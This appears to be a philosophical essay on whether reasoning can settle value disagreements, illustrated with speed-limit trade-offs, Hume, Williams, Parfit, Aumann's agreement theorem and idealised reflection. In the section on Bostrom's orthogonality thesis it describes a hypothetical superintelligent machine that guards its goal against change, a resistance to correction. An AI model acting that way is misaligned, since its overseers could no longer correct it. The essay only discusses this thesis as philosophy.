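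Broome says that if "better" is vague, one of the choices was definitely wrong. On any precise meaning of the word, either the safe journey was better than staying, or staying was at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one. But there may be no answer to which choice was wrong.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), Chang replies that the student needn't have made a mistake. She thinks hard cases leave people free to change direction, even if they lose something by it. When options are on a par, a person can also create a new reason by committing to one, which may stop them from switching later. She adds that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by declaring the man bald, but a teacher who can't rank two very different finger paintings doesn't settle which is more beautiful by naming a winner.

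The finger paintings suggest that hard choices aren't just about how to use words, but they don't rule out that we are simply ignorant of which option is better. Broome's argument is stronger as a warning about a series of choices than as a proof that "better" is merely vague. Which explanation is right matters for the argument about intelligence, because a better reasoner could discover a ranking only if the problem is ignorance. Chang describes one world in which people see at once which option is best, and another in which they have to work it out. Intelligence could bring people from the second world to the first, but neither world contains the kind of hard case she has in mind.

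Asking people to choose doesn't reliably reveal which explanation is right. A planner forced to choose between A and B will pick one, and an observer might wrongly infer that the planner has settled how much weight each criterion gets. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who have several priorities and may be unable to decide between them, for example between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their own mother. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

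Computing the Pareto frontier doesn't help with this either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that an AI system using this method can't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones.

### Choosing when no option is best

The Indian economist Amartya Sen distinguished a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. For the planner with a range of weights, A and B are both maximal but neither is best. If only a best option can be justified, the planner can't justify any choice. If a maximal option is enough, the planner may choose either A or B, and only C and D would be mistakes.

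Some options aren't the best at any fixed weight, even though no other option beats them on both criteria. Suppose B took 106,000 hours instead of 95,000. No other policy would beat it on both criteria, but A would be better overall if an injury counted for more than about 4,667 hours, and C would be better overall if it counted for fewer than 6,000. At least one of them would therefore be better than B at any weight. A planner who believes in a correct but unknown weight should reject this version of B, but one who thinks there is no correct weight doesn't have that reason to reject it.

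"Not worse" is a weaker condition than "at least as good". In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden considers the principle that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many well-known writers have replaced "at least as good" with "not worse". If some outcomes are on a par, that version can produce a cycle in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

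The American economist Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A council might accept any policy with at most 8 injuries and 115,000 hours. B and D both qualify, so a council that looks at D first will stop there, although B is better on both criteria.

There are two kinds of reason for satisficing. One is that searching takes time and effort, and greater intelligence weakens this reason by reducing both. The other is that some philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, see contentment with a moderate amount of a good as a virtue. Faster searches don't affect this second reason. Satisficing avoids weights, but someone has to choose the thresholds. For example, if the council lowered its limit on travel time to 105,000 hours, only B would qualify.

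### Refining options and values

The engineer who designed E shows that people can sometimes escape a dilemma by thinking harder about their options. London and Mohseni (2025) try to prove when this kind of thinking is worthwhile in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their model, a person splits an option into more specific versions and works out how much each is worth. For instance, a council that wants a lower speed limit might separate a limit that applies all day from one that applies only when children are travelling to and from school.

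In the simplest theorem, refining the favourite option before choosing has a positive expected benefit if four assumptions hold. The person's present valuation of the option equals what they expect it to be worth, on average, after closer thought. There is some chance that its versions will differ in value. The thinking takes no time or other resources, and the person can choose between the versions afterwards.

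Suppose a council values a plan at 50 points. The plan has two versions, and the council thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are worth 60 and 40 points, and a 50 per cent chance that both are worth 50. If it adopts the plan without looking closer, and is equally likely to end up with either version, it can expect 50 points. If it looks first, it can choose the better version, so it gets 60 points half the time and 50 the other half, an average of 55. If looking closer takes time and effort, and each further refinement brings a smaller gain, the council should stop when the next gain is worth less than the time and effort it would take.

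Another theorem deals with two values that have no common scale. Suppose the limit during school travel times results in 4 injuries and takes 94,000 hours, because all the injuries that the all-day limit prevents happen at those times. It beats B on both criteria and matches A on injuries while taking much less time. A council that was torn between A and B can choose it without deciding what an injury is worth. London and Mohseni say this bypasses the uncertainty about weights rather than resolving it.

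The theorem is weaker than it may sound. It assumes that the person gives some positive probability to finding a version that wins on every value, and concludes that such a discovery has a positive probability. The authors call the assumption mild, and it is, but the probability could be one in a million.

London and Mohseni also apply the idea to conflicts between people. An arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. They could each take half, but then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker takes all the rind, each gets twice as much of what they want as they would from half the orange. People with different moral views can sometimes make similar trades. London and Mohseni argue that refinement can also create shared gains in contests that look zero-sum, unless the rules fix the total, as in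 poker. Their proof also assumes that good news for one side doesn't tend to be bad news for the other.

For bargaining, they use the mathematician John Nash's solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. They state that if the parties might weight the parts differently, both can expect to gain from refinement. This isn't true in general, because the proof assumes that neither party's payoff can fall when more divisions become possible, and under Nash's solution one party's payoff can fall.

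Suppose the arborist wants only the seeds, while the baker gets 90 per cent of the orange's value from the seeds and 10 per cent from the rind. The first fifth of either part provides 60 per cent of that part's value, the next three fifths 36 per cent and the last fifth 4 per cent. If the whole orange is worth 1 to each person, splitting both parts in half gives each of them 0.78. If they can divide the seeds and rind separately, Nash's solution gives the baker all the rind and the arborist about 59 per cent of the seeds. The arborist's payoff rises to about 0.84, and the baker's falls to about 0.75. The baker would have expected to lose from this change even if, at the start, they had thought the rind was as likely as the seeds to be the part they both mainly wanted.

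The main idea holds even if the criteria cannot be put on one scale. Giving the arborist 51 per cent of the seeds and the baker everything else would leave both better off than an even split. When people value the parts differently, careful thought can reveal a division that is better for both, but whether both gain depends on the rule they use to choose one.

### Does this only postpone the weighing?

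*The Specification Trap*, a paper about AI systems that optimise for a fixed description of human values, argues that methods with several objectives only postpone the need to weigh those objectives. Such a system could keep a whole Pareto frontier of policies and avoid weights for a while, but eventually it has to act on one policy. It must then use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. *The Specification Trap* argues that asking a person every time doesn't scale, and that choosing arbitrarily abandons the claim to follow human values. It also rejects adding higher-level preferences about how to settle conflicts, because those preferences can conflict too.

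This objection holds for the original choice between A, B and C, because drawing the frontier rules out D but doesn't determine which of the others is best. It doesn't apply when someone finds a policy like E at no extra cost, because that policy is optimal at every weight. London and Mohseni's results give more reason to look for such policies, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find one.

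The paper also dismisses arbitrary choice too quickly. If A and B are on a par, a council that tosses a coin between them isn't ignoring a better option, and it hasn't implicitly decided that an injury is worth exactly 8,333 hours.

Arbitrary choices become riskier when there are many of them. Suppose the council has two identical roads and chooses A for one and C for the other. Together they cause 14 injuries and take 208,000 hours. Choosing B for both would cause the same 14 injuries but take only 190,000 hours. An intelligent adviser could point out the 18,000 wasted hours without knowing what an injury is worth. The council can avoid this kind of waste by using the same weight on both roads, but any weight would do, so the need for consistency doesn't determine which one to use.

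## Can reasoning choose between ends, or only between means?

Two councils can each apply one weight consistently to all their roads and still disagree, because one counts a serious injury as 2,000 hours of travel and the other as 10,000. Neither council is necessarily wasting time or mistaken about the roads. If a more intelligent adviser could show one of them that it cares about the wrong things, or gives them the wrong weights, intelligence could settle disputes about ends. The argument that it can't depends on the assumption that greater intelligence makes people no better at choosing their ends.

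### Hume on reason and desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known defence of this premise in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions, including calm ones such as kindness to children. He thought people often mistake the calm ones for reason because they cause so little disturbance.

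One of Hume's arguments is that reasoning can direct a desire towards something new but can't produce a desire by itself. Reasoning discovers connections, such as which causes have which effects. A merchant adds up an account to find out what sum will pay a debt, but the total wouldn't motivate someone who didn't care about the debt or anything else money can do.

Hume also argued that a passion such as thirst can't be true or false because it doesn't represent anything, whereas a belief that the road is dry represents the road and can be false. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He denied that the fault in this preference is an error in reasoning, but he wasn't recommending the preference.

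Anger seems to be a counterexample to Hume's view, because an angry person usually thinks that somebody has done wrong, and may be mistaken. Hume would reply that the judgment is mistaken, not the anger. That reply works if the judgment is about who dented a car. If the judgment is about whether denting the car was wrong, whether the reply works depends on whether such judgments can be true, which moral realists and their opponents dispute.

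In another paragraph of the *Treatise*, Hume noticed that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, calls this paragraph one of the most discussed in the book. On the invented road described earlier, raising the limit from 80 to 100 km/h saves a million hours a year and adds two deaths. The conclusion that the limit ought to stay at 80 doesn't follow without the further premise that two lives matter more than a million hours, which is a value judgment.

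Because of this gap, nobody can deduce the right weight from crash data alone, however good the data are. The extra premise may still be within the reach of reason, since people can reason about whales even though facts about traffic don't entail anything about them.

### Do reasons depend on what a person already cares about?

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the *internal* interpretation, the statement is true only if the action would serve a motive the person has or could reach by deliberating from their existing motives. On the *external* interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are.

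Williams took an example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation that starts from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. So he has no internal reason to enlist, and his family must mean that he has an external one.

Williams thought it very plausible that all such external claims are false. A reason has to be something a person could act on. Owen could act on the family tradition only if he came to believe that it gave him a reason, and he would then have a new motive. For the family to be right, correct deliberation would have to lead him to that motive. If he could reach it by deliberating from his existing motives, he already had an internal reason. Otherwise, Williams saw nothing for the deliberation to start from.

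An opponent can reply that Owen might simply come to see that the tradition matters, much as people sometimes realise that a joke was cruel. The opponent can add that seeing such things correctly is part of reasoning well. Williams thought that anyone who believes in this kind of reasoning should have to explain it. The demand is reasonable but leaves the question open, because the opponent may still meet it.

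### Reasoning about ends that a Humean can accept

Hume and Williams both allow people to reason about their ends in several ways. One is to discover that an end rests on a false belief. In Hume's example, someone wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, and stops wanting it once they learn that it doesn't. Williams describes a person who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, thinking the petrol is gin. The person has no reason to drink the mixture, despite wanting to.

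People can also discover that what they took for an end was only a means. A commuter may think they value driving at 120 km/h for its own sake, until a fast train opens and they realize they only wanted to be home before their children's bedtime.

Williams says that when ends conflict, people can look for a way to combine them, perhaps by pursuing one after the other, or consider which they care about more. He adds that comparing them doesn't require measuring them in a common unit. People can also work out what a vague end amounts to, such as what would make an evening entertaining. And they can use their imagination. Residents who want a fast road through the town centre, for example, may change their minds after picturing themselves crossing it with a pram.

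Sometimes a person would do better without one of their ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. The relationship would take so much effort that she would have to abandon everything else she cares about. She knows the attempt is hopeless, but she keeps trying as long as she values the relationship for its own sake. Her other ends therefore give her a reason to get rid of this one, if she can.

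A more intelligent person would probably be better at all of this, so intelligence probably has some bearing on ends. The Humean claim is only that reasoning can't condemn an end that rests on no mistake, fits with the person's other ends and survives a vivid understanding of what it involves. Williams accepts the uncomfortable consequence that someone who needs medicine but truly has no interest in being healthy, even after deliberating with accurate beliefs, has no internal reason to take it. He adds that we can seldom be confident that anyone is like this, because we usually suspect that the person does want to be well.

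### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom quotes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows how bad the suffering will be and that he will be the one who feels it, and when Tuesday arrives he minds pain like anyone else.

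The man has made no mistake about the facts, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, then Hume was wrong, because people can have irrational ends without any false belief.

The American philosopher Sharon Street, who sides with Hume, has defended the man. The philosopher Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her two interpretations of the case. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he is almost like two people at war, one of whom arranges agony for the other. If he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he may be more like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from pain. In that case he hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so it makes sense for him to schedule his pain then.

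Chappell replies with a version that removes the monk's calm. The man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the suffering, and if necessary it will make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, his preference looks as irrational as it did at first.

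This seems a good answer to Street. A Humean can still say that the man is bizarre but not irrational, and that he seems irrational to us only because we all have a concern he lacks. That position is consistent, but it requires giving up the judgment that he is irrational, and few judgments about rationality seem more secure.

Other Humeans prefer to agree that the man is irrational and explain why in terms of his own desires. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses the philosopher David Sobel's principle that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. By this principle, Parfit's man already has a reason to avoid the agony, because he will want to avoid it when Tuesday comes.

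Sobel defends the principle by saying that it serves a person's concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes future concerns already count. The principle also has odd results. If you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and live only to make money, a life that doesn't attract you now, the principle implies that you should start helping that future person get rich. Shemmer concludes that future reasons count now in some cases but not in others.

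If Parfit is right, reason can condemn an end that treats identical pains differently because they fall on different days of the week. This would refute Hume's general claim that reason cannot judge ends, but it would do little to settle ordinary disputes, because people who disagree about speed limits seldom rely on such arbitrary distinctions.

### Does reasoning about means require a standard for ends?

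Many followers of Hume think rationality requires only that people take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this position is unstable, because nothing can require people to take the means to their ends unless some ends are required too.

If people's ends were whatever they actually pursue, nobody could fail to pursue their own ends, so nobody could break the rule about means. Hubin compares such a rule to the king in *The Little Prince*, whose subjects always obey him because he commands only what they were going to do anyway. The Humean can avoid this by separating what people really want from what they pursue. A driver may really want to reach old age but pursue a gap in the traffic. Korsgaard replies that if the driver *ought* to do what they really want, the Humean has given that want a special authority that no rule about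 means can explain.

Her own explanation comes from Immanuel Kant. As Wallace (2001) summarises it, choosing to do something means accepting a general principle about what counts as a reason, and this commits the person to Kant's moral law.

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) describes and rejects a related argument. On this argument, the rule about means applies to people whatever they want, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. Anyone who accepts one requirement of this kind, the argument goes, has no principled ground for ruling out others, including moral ones.

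Hubin answers Korsgaard with a comparison to law. A statute is valid if legislators passed it in accordance with the basic rules of the legal system. The basic rules themselves can't be valid or invalid in this way, because they define validity, and they have that role simply because people accept them. Similarly, Hubin says, a person's ultimate ends are facts about their psychology and are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. Calling an action rationally advisable means only that it serves those ends.

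This reply is consistent, but it makes rationality less impressive. Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against what is rationally advisable for them in this sense. Anyone who wants "rational" to mean what a person should do, all things considered, will find his definition too weak.

Finlay denies that people are required to take the means to their ends. If he could give his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing one, he says, it wouldn't follow that he ought to steal it, since he could reasonably give up the idea. At most, then, the rule would require people either to take the necessary means or to drop the end. Finlay argues that even improved versions of the rule can't meet two conditions: that it is possible to break the rule, and that everyone can recognise it as reasonable.

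Finlay's either-or version is useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion. A government that adopts Vision Zero but won't lower speed limits or pay for barriers is being inconsistent. It could fix this by changing its policies or by abandoning the goal, and the rule about means doesn't determine which. Korsgaard would add that some ends are required, so the government may not be free to drop this one. Even if she is right, that doesn't establish how much weight those ends should have on a particular road.

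### Are some ends simply correct?

Moral realists believe that some things are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them. Many think people discover such truths by reasoning, as mathematicians discover truths about numbers. On this view, someone who fully understands suffering but doesn't think it matters has missed a truth, and a better reasoner would be less likely to miss it.

A Humean can reply that someone can see the correct end without adopting it. For example, a person might agree that suffering is bad and do nothing about it. Some realists answer that anyone who fully understood that suffering is bad would care about it, but they then have to explain how a belief can create a desire by itself.

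The Humean may also question the comparison with mathematics. Mathematicians can prove their results, and a false claim in arithmetic contradicts other things they know, but the claim that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter seems to lead to no contradiction. The claim that the world began five minutes ago, with all our memories and fossils in place, doesn't lead to one either, yet it would be unreasonable to believe it. The realist can say that ends, too, need more than consistency to be reasonable.

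In that respect the comparison holds up, but it weakens the realist's claim about intelligence. If finding the correct ends depends on having sensible starting points as well as on drawing inferences, a reasoner with bad starting points could become much cleverer without getting any closer to them. (Whether unlimited reflection would eventually correct the starting points is a further question.)

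### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, applied the distinction between intelligence and ends to machines. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

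Bostrom uses "intelligence" to refer to skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He doesn't need to decide whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could still be a brilliant planner. He also doesn't need to deny that there are moral facts. Even if everyone who fully understood those facts would act on them, a machine might plan superbly but lack some ability needed to understand them.

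Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". A machine that wanted to be much less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal took twenty years to check would be useless. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the machine's own intelligence and goals too complex to work with. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

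In one argument, Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited computing power and some strange goal, who tries to build a machine that could exist in our world and pursue that goal effectively. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe. He also points out that in some designs the goal is a separate part that a programmer can replace. A route planner, for instance, could use the same search to find the fastest road or the one with the fewest lorries.

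These are good arguments that such minds are possible, but they don't show that they are likely, which depends on how people build them. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine a chosen goal. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, but don't prove it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models. These systems learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with knowledge. He thinks they need those values to judge what is relevant, because no machine could work through every possible outcome of its actions. This is a reason to expect such systems to have somewhat human values, but it doesn't rule out building a different kind of machine. Human writing also contains opposite views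 about speed limits, so a system that absorbed all of it would absorb the disagreement too.

Whether a brilliant sand-counter would be *rational* is a separate question. Some moral realists object that a sufficiently capable reasoner would notice that counting sand isn't worth doing. The machine might need to understand people and their moral philosophy extremely well to achieve its goal, and it would be odd if it could follow every argument about what matters but never apply one to that goal. People, after all, sometimes reason their way out of desires that evolution gave them.

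Defenders of the thesis can reply that understanding an argument doesn't require being moved by it, just as a historian can understand a religion without converting. The machine would also have a reason to protect its goal because, as Bostrom points out, an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. A sand-counter would judge a change of goal by how much sand it would end up counting, and would usually decide against it.

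That reply works best for a machine with a precise and fixed goal. Bostrom says people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. A machine with similarly vague goals might revise them as it learned more. The realists' objection is therefore a plausible prediction about some machines, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't keep the goal of counting sand.

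### Two meanings of "intelligence"

*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's work, points out that intelligence, if defined as skill at reasoning about means, does not guarantee the wisdom and benevolence people often expect from it. Armstrong would prefer the word "efficiency", which has fewer associations.

Someone could instead define intelligence to include wisdom about ends. A brilliant planner with worthless goals would then not be very intelligent. The argument that intelligence can't settle which goals are right would fail by definition, because anyone intelligent enough would have the right goals. But this definition would be no more informative than Bostrom's, which makes the separation between intelligence and goals look obvious.

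Suppose two advisers forecast crashes equally well and think of the same options, but one recommends a speed limit of 80 km/h and the other 100 km/h. On the broader definition, the adviser with the better ends may be more intelligent. The council can't use that definition to choose between them, because it would first have to know which ends are better.

Changing the definition of intelligence doesn't answer the two remaining questions, which are whether judgments about ends can be correct and, if so, whether people who get better at prediction and inference also get better at judging ends correctly.

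### Which ends in a speed-limit dispute could be mistaken?

Some of the ends that people bring to a dispute about speed limits wouldn't survive careful thought:

| What someone wants | What reasoning could show | What happens to the end |
|---|---|---|
| To drive at 110 km/h instead of 100, to save a lot of time | It saves 33 seconds over 10 km | It weakens or disappears |
| Everyone to drive at the same speed | They want this only because they think it prevents crashes | It lasts only as long as the evidence supports it |
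| No road deaths, no lower limits and no spending on barriers | They can't have all of these | They have to give up at least one |
| Fewer road deaths on every day except Tuesday | The day makes no difference to the victims | Parfit would call it irrational, but a strict Humean would call it strange |
| Fewer road deaths, for their own sake | No mistake | It survives |
| The pleasure of driving fast | How much danger it causes to others | It may survive, but other ends can outweigh it |

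A driver who gives no weight to strangers' lives is a harder case. A Humean can look for something else the driver cares about, such as a daughter who walks to school along a similar road. If there is nothing, the Humean can still condemn the driver and support a law to stop them, but can't say the driver has reasoned badly. A moral realist can say the driver is mistaken about what matters, which is closer to what most people think.

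Most disputes about speed limits are instead between people who care about both lives and time but weigh them differently. One person may count a death as 300,000 hours of travel, and another as 600,000. A realist may believe that one of these weights is closer to the truth, but showing this would require an argument about the number itself. Neither Parfit's example nor Korsgaard's argument provides one.

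## Would unlimited reasoning bring everyone to the same answer?

One person who counts a death as 300,000 hours of travel and another who counts it as 600,000 might agree if they both thought about it for longer. *Idealised reflection* is reasoning about one's values without error, with full information and unlimited time. Some philosophers expect it to produce *convergence*, where people with different starting points arrive at the same view. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent adviser could work out that view and tell a council which weight to use, and step 4 of the argument about intelligence would fail.

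### Two engineers who talk until they agree

The game theorist Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that certain disagreements about facts can't last. He considered two people who start with the same *priors*, the probabilities they assign before receiving any evidence, and then revise them after receiving different evidence. A fact is *common knowledge* between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that if their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

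Suppose a road has one of four kinds of surface, all equally likely, and a lower speed limit would prevent crashes only on kinds 1 and 4. Ines learns from a test whether the surface is kind 1 or 2, as opposed to kind 3 or 4. Karl learns from a different test only whether it is kind 4. Each knows which test the other ran but not the result. The surface is in fact kind 1, and they take turns announcing how likely it is that a lower limit would prevent crashes.

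| Speaker | Kinds the speaker thinks possible | Announcement | What the listener can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 2 | 1/2 | Nothing, because she would have said 1/2 after either result |
| Karl | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | It isn't kind 4, or he would have said 1 |
| Ines | 1, 2 | 1/2 | It isn't kind 3, or she would now have said 0 |
| Karl | 1, 2 | 1/2 | Nothing new, and they agree |

Ines repeats her first figure, but it gives more information the second time. If she had narrowed the surface down to kinds 3 and 4, she would now know it was kind 3, because Karl has ruled out kind 4, and her figure would have changed.

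Aumann used an example with this structure to show why knowing each other's figures isn't enough. Before anyone speaks, Ines can work out that Karl's figure is 1/3, and Karl can work out that hers is 1/2. But Karl thinks the surface might be kind 3, and in that case Ines couldn't tell whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. The figures aren't yet common knowledge, so the two can go on disagreeing.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ines's figure is p and Karl's is q. Then it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in a certain set of possibilities, and everywhere in that set Ines's evidence would lead her to p and Karl's would lead him to q. Divide the set into parts, one for each thing Ines might have learned. Since the event has probability p given each part, it has probability p given the whole set. Dividing the same set by what Karl might have learned gives q. Ines and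 Karl share a prior, so they must give the event the same probability given the whole set, and p equals q.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who exchange figures in this way always agree after a finite number of rounds, if each could have learned only finitely many things. But for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both repeat the same conflicting figures until they agree in the last one.

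Agreement of this kind can still leave evidence unused. Suppose Ines looks at one tossed coin and Karl looks at another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the probability at 1/2, and they will never change their estimates by exchanging them, because neither can tell from the other's estimate how the other's coin landed. If they showed each other the coins, they would know the answer.

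The theorem rests on further assumptions, which Lederman identifies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge that the two people share a particular prior, that both revise it by the standard rule and only in response to truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Real people seldom know this much about each other.

### Different priors and different weights

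Suppose Karl had started by thinking that kind 1 was three times as likely as kind 2. After he and Ines had shared all their evidence, he would put the chance that a lower limit would help at 3/4, while she would put it at 1/2. Each could know exactly why the other disagreed, and neither would have anything left to learn from the other.

Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about adding up utilities, argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If he's right, priors like Karl's and Ines's can't both be reasonable. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. This might count against Harsanyi's view, but Aumann didn't think it was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors.

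Enough evidence can lead people to agree on a question of fact, even without a common prior. Suppose Karl thinks a claim is 1,000 times more likely to be false than true, and each new finding is twice as likely if the claim is true. Ten findings multiply the odds by 1,024, so he considers the claim about as likely to be true as false. After twenty, he considers it about 1,000 times more likely to be true than false. This works as long as he initially gave the claim some chance and accepts what the findings indicate.

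Ines and Karl could agree on every probability and still disagree about a limit, because they give a death different weights. She counts it as 600,000 hours and he counts it as 300,000.

A moral realist could try to apply the theorem to weights by treating the correct weight as a fact. Ines and Karl could then each give a probability that the correct weight is above 500,000 hours, and the theorem would apply if they had the same prior about that. But there is little reason to expect people to share such a prior. It is also hard to name a finding that would be twice as likely if the correct weight were 600,000 hours as it would be if it were 300,000.

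### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that reasoning would produce agreement about values too. On his account, people have a reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. This resembles Bernard Williams's view that reasons depend on what a person could come to want through deliberation. Smith added that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any circumstances. Without that convergence, he thought, there would be no reasons of the kind people claim to have.

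Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out Smith's three replies to people who think moral disagreement makes it implausible that fully rational people would agree. First, people already agree firmly about many moral questions. Second, argument helped to end past disputes that looked just as intractable as present ones. Third, when a present dispute seems hopeless, something such as poor reasoning or ignorance of the facts can often explain it. Smith concludes that the historical record is evidence that fully rational people would agree.

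Hassan's main objection is that people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. In an experiment from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a still spot of light in a dark room, where it appeared to move. People at first gave very different estimates of how far it moved, but their estimates grew more alike when they had to share them with a group. In moral arguments, people may likewise give way to a charming speaker, to the majority or to whoever holds power.

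So Smith also has to show that people changed their minds for good reasons. Williams thought that even complete agreement in ethics wouldn't be like agreement in science. Scientists may converge because they are discovering what the world is like, but he saw no comparable explanation for convergence in ethics.

Smith's historical examples, such as slavery and women's rights, are also easier to settle than a dispute about weights. Defenders of slavery had to believe many false things about the people they enslaved, and often had money at stake. Two people who count everyone's death equally can still choose different weights, 300,000 and 600,000 hours, even if neither has false beliefs or money at stake.

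### Advisers who have lived every life

Other philosophers have used idealised reflection to explain what is good for one person. On an *ideal-adviser theory*, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to have it. Peter Railton developed a well-known version in the 1980s. It assumes that each adviser would have a definite view, but it doesn't require different people's advisers to agree.

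David Sobel objected in 1994 that no adviser could have all the necessary information at once. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser may need to know what each is like from the inside. An Amish farmer's experience may be shaped by never having known another way of life, and an adviser who remembers ten years as a city lawyer can't have that experience. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but someone suddenly holding all those memories might not judge each life as it really was.

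In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that the information a person can take in also depends on their character. Someone may need to be solitary by nature to appreciate a hermit's life and sociable by nature to appreciate a politician's. An adviser who had changed enough to appreciate everything might no longer have any authority over the original person. Most people would listen to advice from a stranger who had the same information but a quite different personality, but they wouldn't feel bound by it.

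Neither objection casts much doubt on ordinary advice. A driver who learns that speeding saves 33 seconds over 10 kilometres can use that information without having experienced a different life. The objections count against the stronger claim that if advisers kept learning, each person would end up with one complete and authoritative set of values. If one person might not have a final view, it is harder to assume that everyone has the same one.

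### The same arguments in a different order

Moral philosophers often reason by what John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. They compare general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit together. Any principle or judgment can be revised, so a person can end up with very different views from the ones they started with.

Suppose a councillor believes three things:

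- The council should pay at most $14 million to prevent one expected death on the roads.
- It should pay $50 million to rescue one trapped child if nothing cheaper would work.
- It should pay as much to save an unknown person as to save a known one.

These beliefs can't all be right. One councillor might give up the first and spend far more on crash barriers. Another might give up the second and put a ceiling on spending for rescues. A third might decide that known people have a special claim. All three would then be consistent. Logic shows that they must give up at least one belief, but which one each person gives up depends on how firmly they held each of them.

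The order of the arguments can also matter. Suppose a person counts a death as equal to 350,000 hours of travel, and adopts the conclusion of any argument unless it is more than 250,000 hours away from their present view. One argument supports 150,000 hours and another supports 550,000. If the person hears the lower figure first, they move to 150,000 and then reject the higher one as absurd. If they hear the higher figure first, they move to 550,000 and reject the lower one. On the invented road with limits of 80, 100 and 120 km/h, the person starts out favouring 100, and ends up favouring 120 in the first case and 80 in the second.

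This way of reasoning is crude, and an ideal reasoner would presumably consider both arguments together. But that reasoner would still have to decide how far to trust an argument whose conclusion seems wrong. There are many reasonable policies between always trusting such arguments, which means accepting some terrible conclusions, and never trusting them, which means learning nothing from them. These policies may lead to different weights.

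### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealised reflection to all of humanity at once. He asked what aim to give an extremely powerful AI system, and didn't trust its programmers to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together.

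In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Williams's drinker makes the same kind of mistake about the petrol. Harder cases require a longer chain of predictions, and Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. *Spread* means the prediction could come out in many ways. *Muddle* means a person's wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

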